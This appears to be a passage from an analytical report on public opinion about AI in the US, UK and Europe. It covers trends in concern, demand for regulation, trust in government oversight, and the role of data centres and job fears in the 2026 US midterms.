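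Other pollsters found more movement. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who answered "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a similar question about people's day-to-day lives but offered no middle option. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected more harm than good grew from 44% to 55%. Part of the increase came from people who had previously given no answer, as in GovAI's American results. Among those who took a side, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%. Concern may therefore have risen again in the last year, although answers to Pew's question have not shown it.

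In the UK, the best comparison comes from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science and AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports the second survey, of 3,513 people in October and November 2024, and compares the answers with those from 2022/23. Of the six uses of AI covered in both surveys, perceived benefits outweighed concerns for all except driverless cars in the first, but for only three in the second. Concern about using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%.

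People became more worried, but they saw about as much benefit as before. The researchers warn that the comparison indicates a trend but doesn't prove one, because the first survey left out Northern Ireland and the second deliberately included more people from some groups, such as those on low incomes. Weighting can only partly correct for this.

Hope and anxiety about AI also rose together elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that 59% of people across the countries surveyed in 2025 saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, up from 55% in 2024, and that the share who felt nervous about these products rose to 52%. In the EU, agreement with the careful-management statement had slipped to 84% by 2024.

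### Did people come to want binding rules?

Most Americans now want more AI regulation. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% thought the government had done too little. Quinnipiac began asking only in 2025, so its results can't show how much demand has grown since GovAI's survey.

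The lead was much smaller when people were asked about future regulation. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans expected that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 27% expected that it would go too far. People who think the government has done too little so far may still worry about what it will do next.

The British surveys referred to binding rules more directly. The share of people who said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022/23 to 72% in 2024. NatCen, which ran the second survey, reports that people across the political spectrum shared this view. Someone could still find a law reassuring without wanting its drawbacks. In a later Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 89% of the UK public backed independent oversight, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

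The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* measured opinion in continental Europe once, in 2023. Deltapoll, which had also carried out GovAI's European interviews, found widespread support for safety testing in nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy. Support for safety testing is more specific than agreement that AI should be carefully managed, but people can support testing without agreeing on whether the law should require it.

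Americans have become less confident in their government's ability to regulate AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence that it could do so effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In 2025, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country in the Stanford chapter, where the average was 54%. Distrust was already common in May 2023, when 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, according to a poll cited in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

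If people distrust the government, they might prefer someone else to oversee AI. To find out, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025 (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). They first asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% chose 6 or higher and 48% chose 10.

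They then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable systems. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a type of organisation, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. Both were more popular than the US government or private firms, even though 72% had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher.

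In a regression by Sargent and colleagues that controlled for age, sex, income and views on competition with China, people who cared more about oversight tended to prefer public and international bodies. For each extra point of importance they gave to oversight, people had about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". The odds were about 12% higher for the US government and about 9% lower for private firms.

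The researchers treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion. It could equally express distrust of every organisation on the list, and without a separate "don't know" option, readers can't tell which was meant. Their second question also asked who should "manage and operate" AI, not who should oversee it. Someone might trust a company to run a system and still want the government to inspect it.

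### Did the 2023 finding predict any of this?

Later opinion agreed with the 2023 finding, in that most people still favoured caution. That doesn't mean the finding predicted it. A survey result helps to predict the future only if it would have been less likely had a different future been on the way. Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Let $E$ be the high agreement in 2023, $F_1$ a future in which concern keeps growing and $F_2$ one in which it levels off. Then

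$$\frac{P(F_1 \mid E)}{P(F_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid F_1)}{P(E \mid F_2)} \times \frac{P(F_1)}{P(F_2)}$$

The last fraction gives the estimated odds of growing concern before the survey. The fraction before it shows how strongly the survey supports one future over the other. If high agreement was equally likely in both futures, that fraction is 1 and the survey doesn't change the odds.

Agreement that AI needs careful management was probably of little use for predicting concern about AI. More than 80% of Americans already agreed in 2018, and concern then held steady in 2021 and 2022, jumped in 2023 and held steady again. Gallup's measure also showed a fall and a recovery. A forecast based on the high level of agreement would have been the same each time.

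The rise in "totally agree" answers is more informative, since it was large and acquiescence bias can't easily explain it. It might have been an early sign of the jump that Pew recorded by August 2023. But GovAI had only two American readings, almost five years apart, so nobody can tell when strong agreement rose. Overall agreement also had only 9 points left to gain after 2023, so answers to the careful-management question could hardly have shown even a doubling of concern.

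### How much did AI matter to voters?

People may agree about an issue for years without basing their votes on it, so how much it matters to them compared with other issues needs separate evidence. The US midterm elections of November 2026 provided some. Democrats won control of Congress after a campaign in which AI was prominent. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters' opposition to data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI, helped shape key races.

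Job losses were another widespread concern. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year. Far fewer people feared for their own work. Among employed adults, 30% were very or somewhat concerned in March 2026 that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 24% in May 2023.

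Electricity was a newer concern. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February 2026, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their main worry about AI, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Candidates had already seen that the issue could win votes. Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 election for governor of Virginia after promising to make data centres pay their "fair share" for power, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

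Observers disagree about how many votes AI changed. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the opposite view, citing exit polls in which a majority of voters called data centres a top issue. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cited an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

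These views conflict less than they seem to. A voter can call several issues major factors, and someone who always votes Democratic can call data centres a major factor without having changed sides. The exit poll question shares a weakness with the careful-management statement, because respondents can say that an issue matters without giving anything up. To show that AI decided votes, pollsters would need to find people who would otherwise have voted differently or stayed at home.

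Local ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted on the issue itself. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, spread across ten states, went against the industry. Places that hold such votes probably have unusually strong opposition, but a Gallup survey in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The ballot results are also the clearest sign of demand for binding rules, though the rules concern where companies can build, not how they develop AI. A person could vote for such a rule because of electricity bills without objecting to chatbots.

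Some of the attention also came from campaign spending. According to Gage, AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates, spent $72.3 million. Groups that favour faster development spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want more safeguards spent $44.4 million. It is hard to separate what voters already cared about from what these groups persuaded them to care about.

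### Did the parties divide?

The gap between Republicans and Democrats in concern about AI closed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. Eom and colleagues likewise found that 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Majorities of both parties in the Annenberg survey thought the government had regulated AI too little.

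Republicans and Democrats did differ in how much they trusted the government to regulate AI, and which party trusted it less changed between 2024 and 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% over that period, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The change of president in January 2025 is the obvious explanation, since people tend to trust a government run by their own party, but it may not be the only one, because the parties also diverged in their confidence in companies. In 2024, nearly equal shares of each party lacked confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked it.

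Politicians divided most clearly over data centres. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour) and found the parties close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned on hard-line positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

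Newsweek also reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats by the time it published were AI "boosters", and concluded that supporters of rapid AI adoption were the most likely to lose. The figures don't establish this without a comparison to the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If most Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, most of the losers would have been too, even if no voter had cared about AI.
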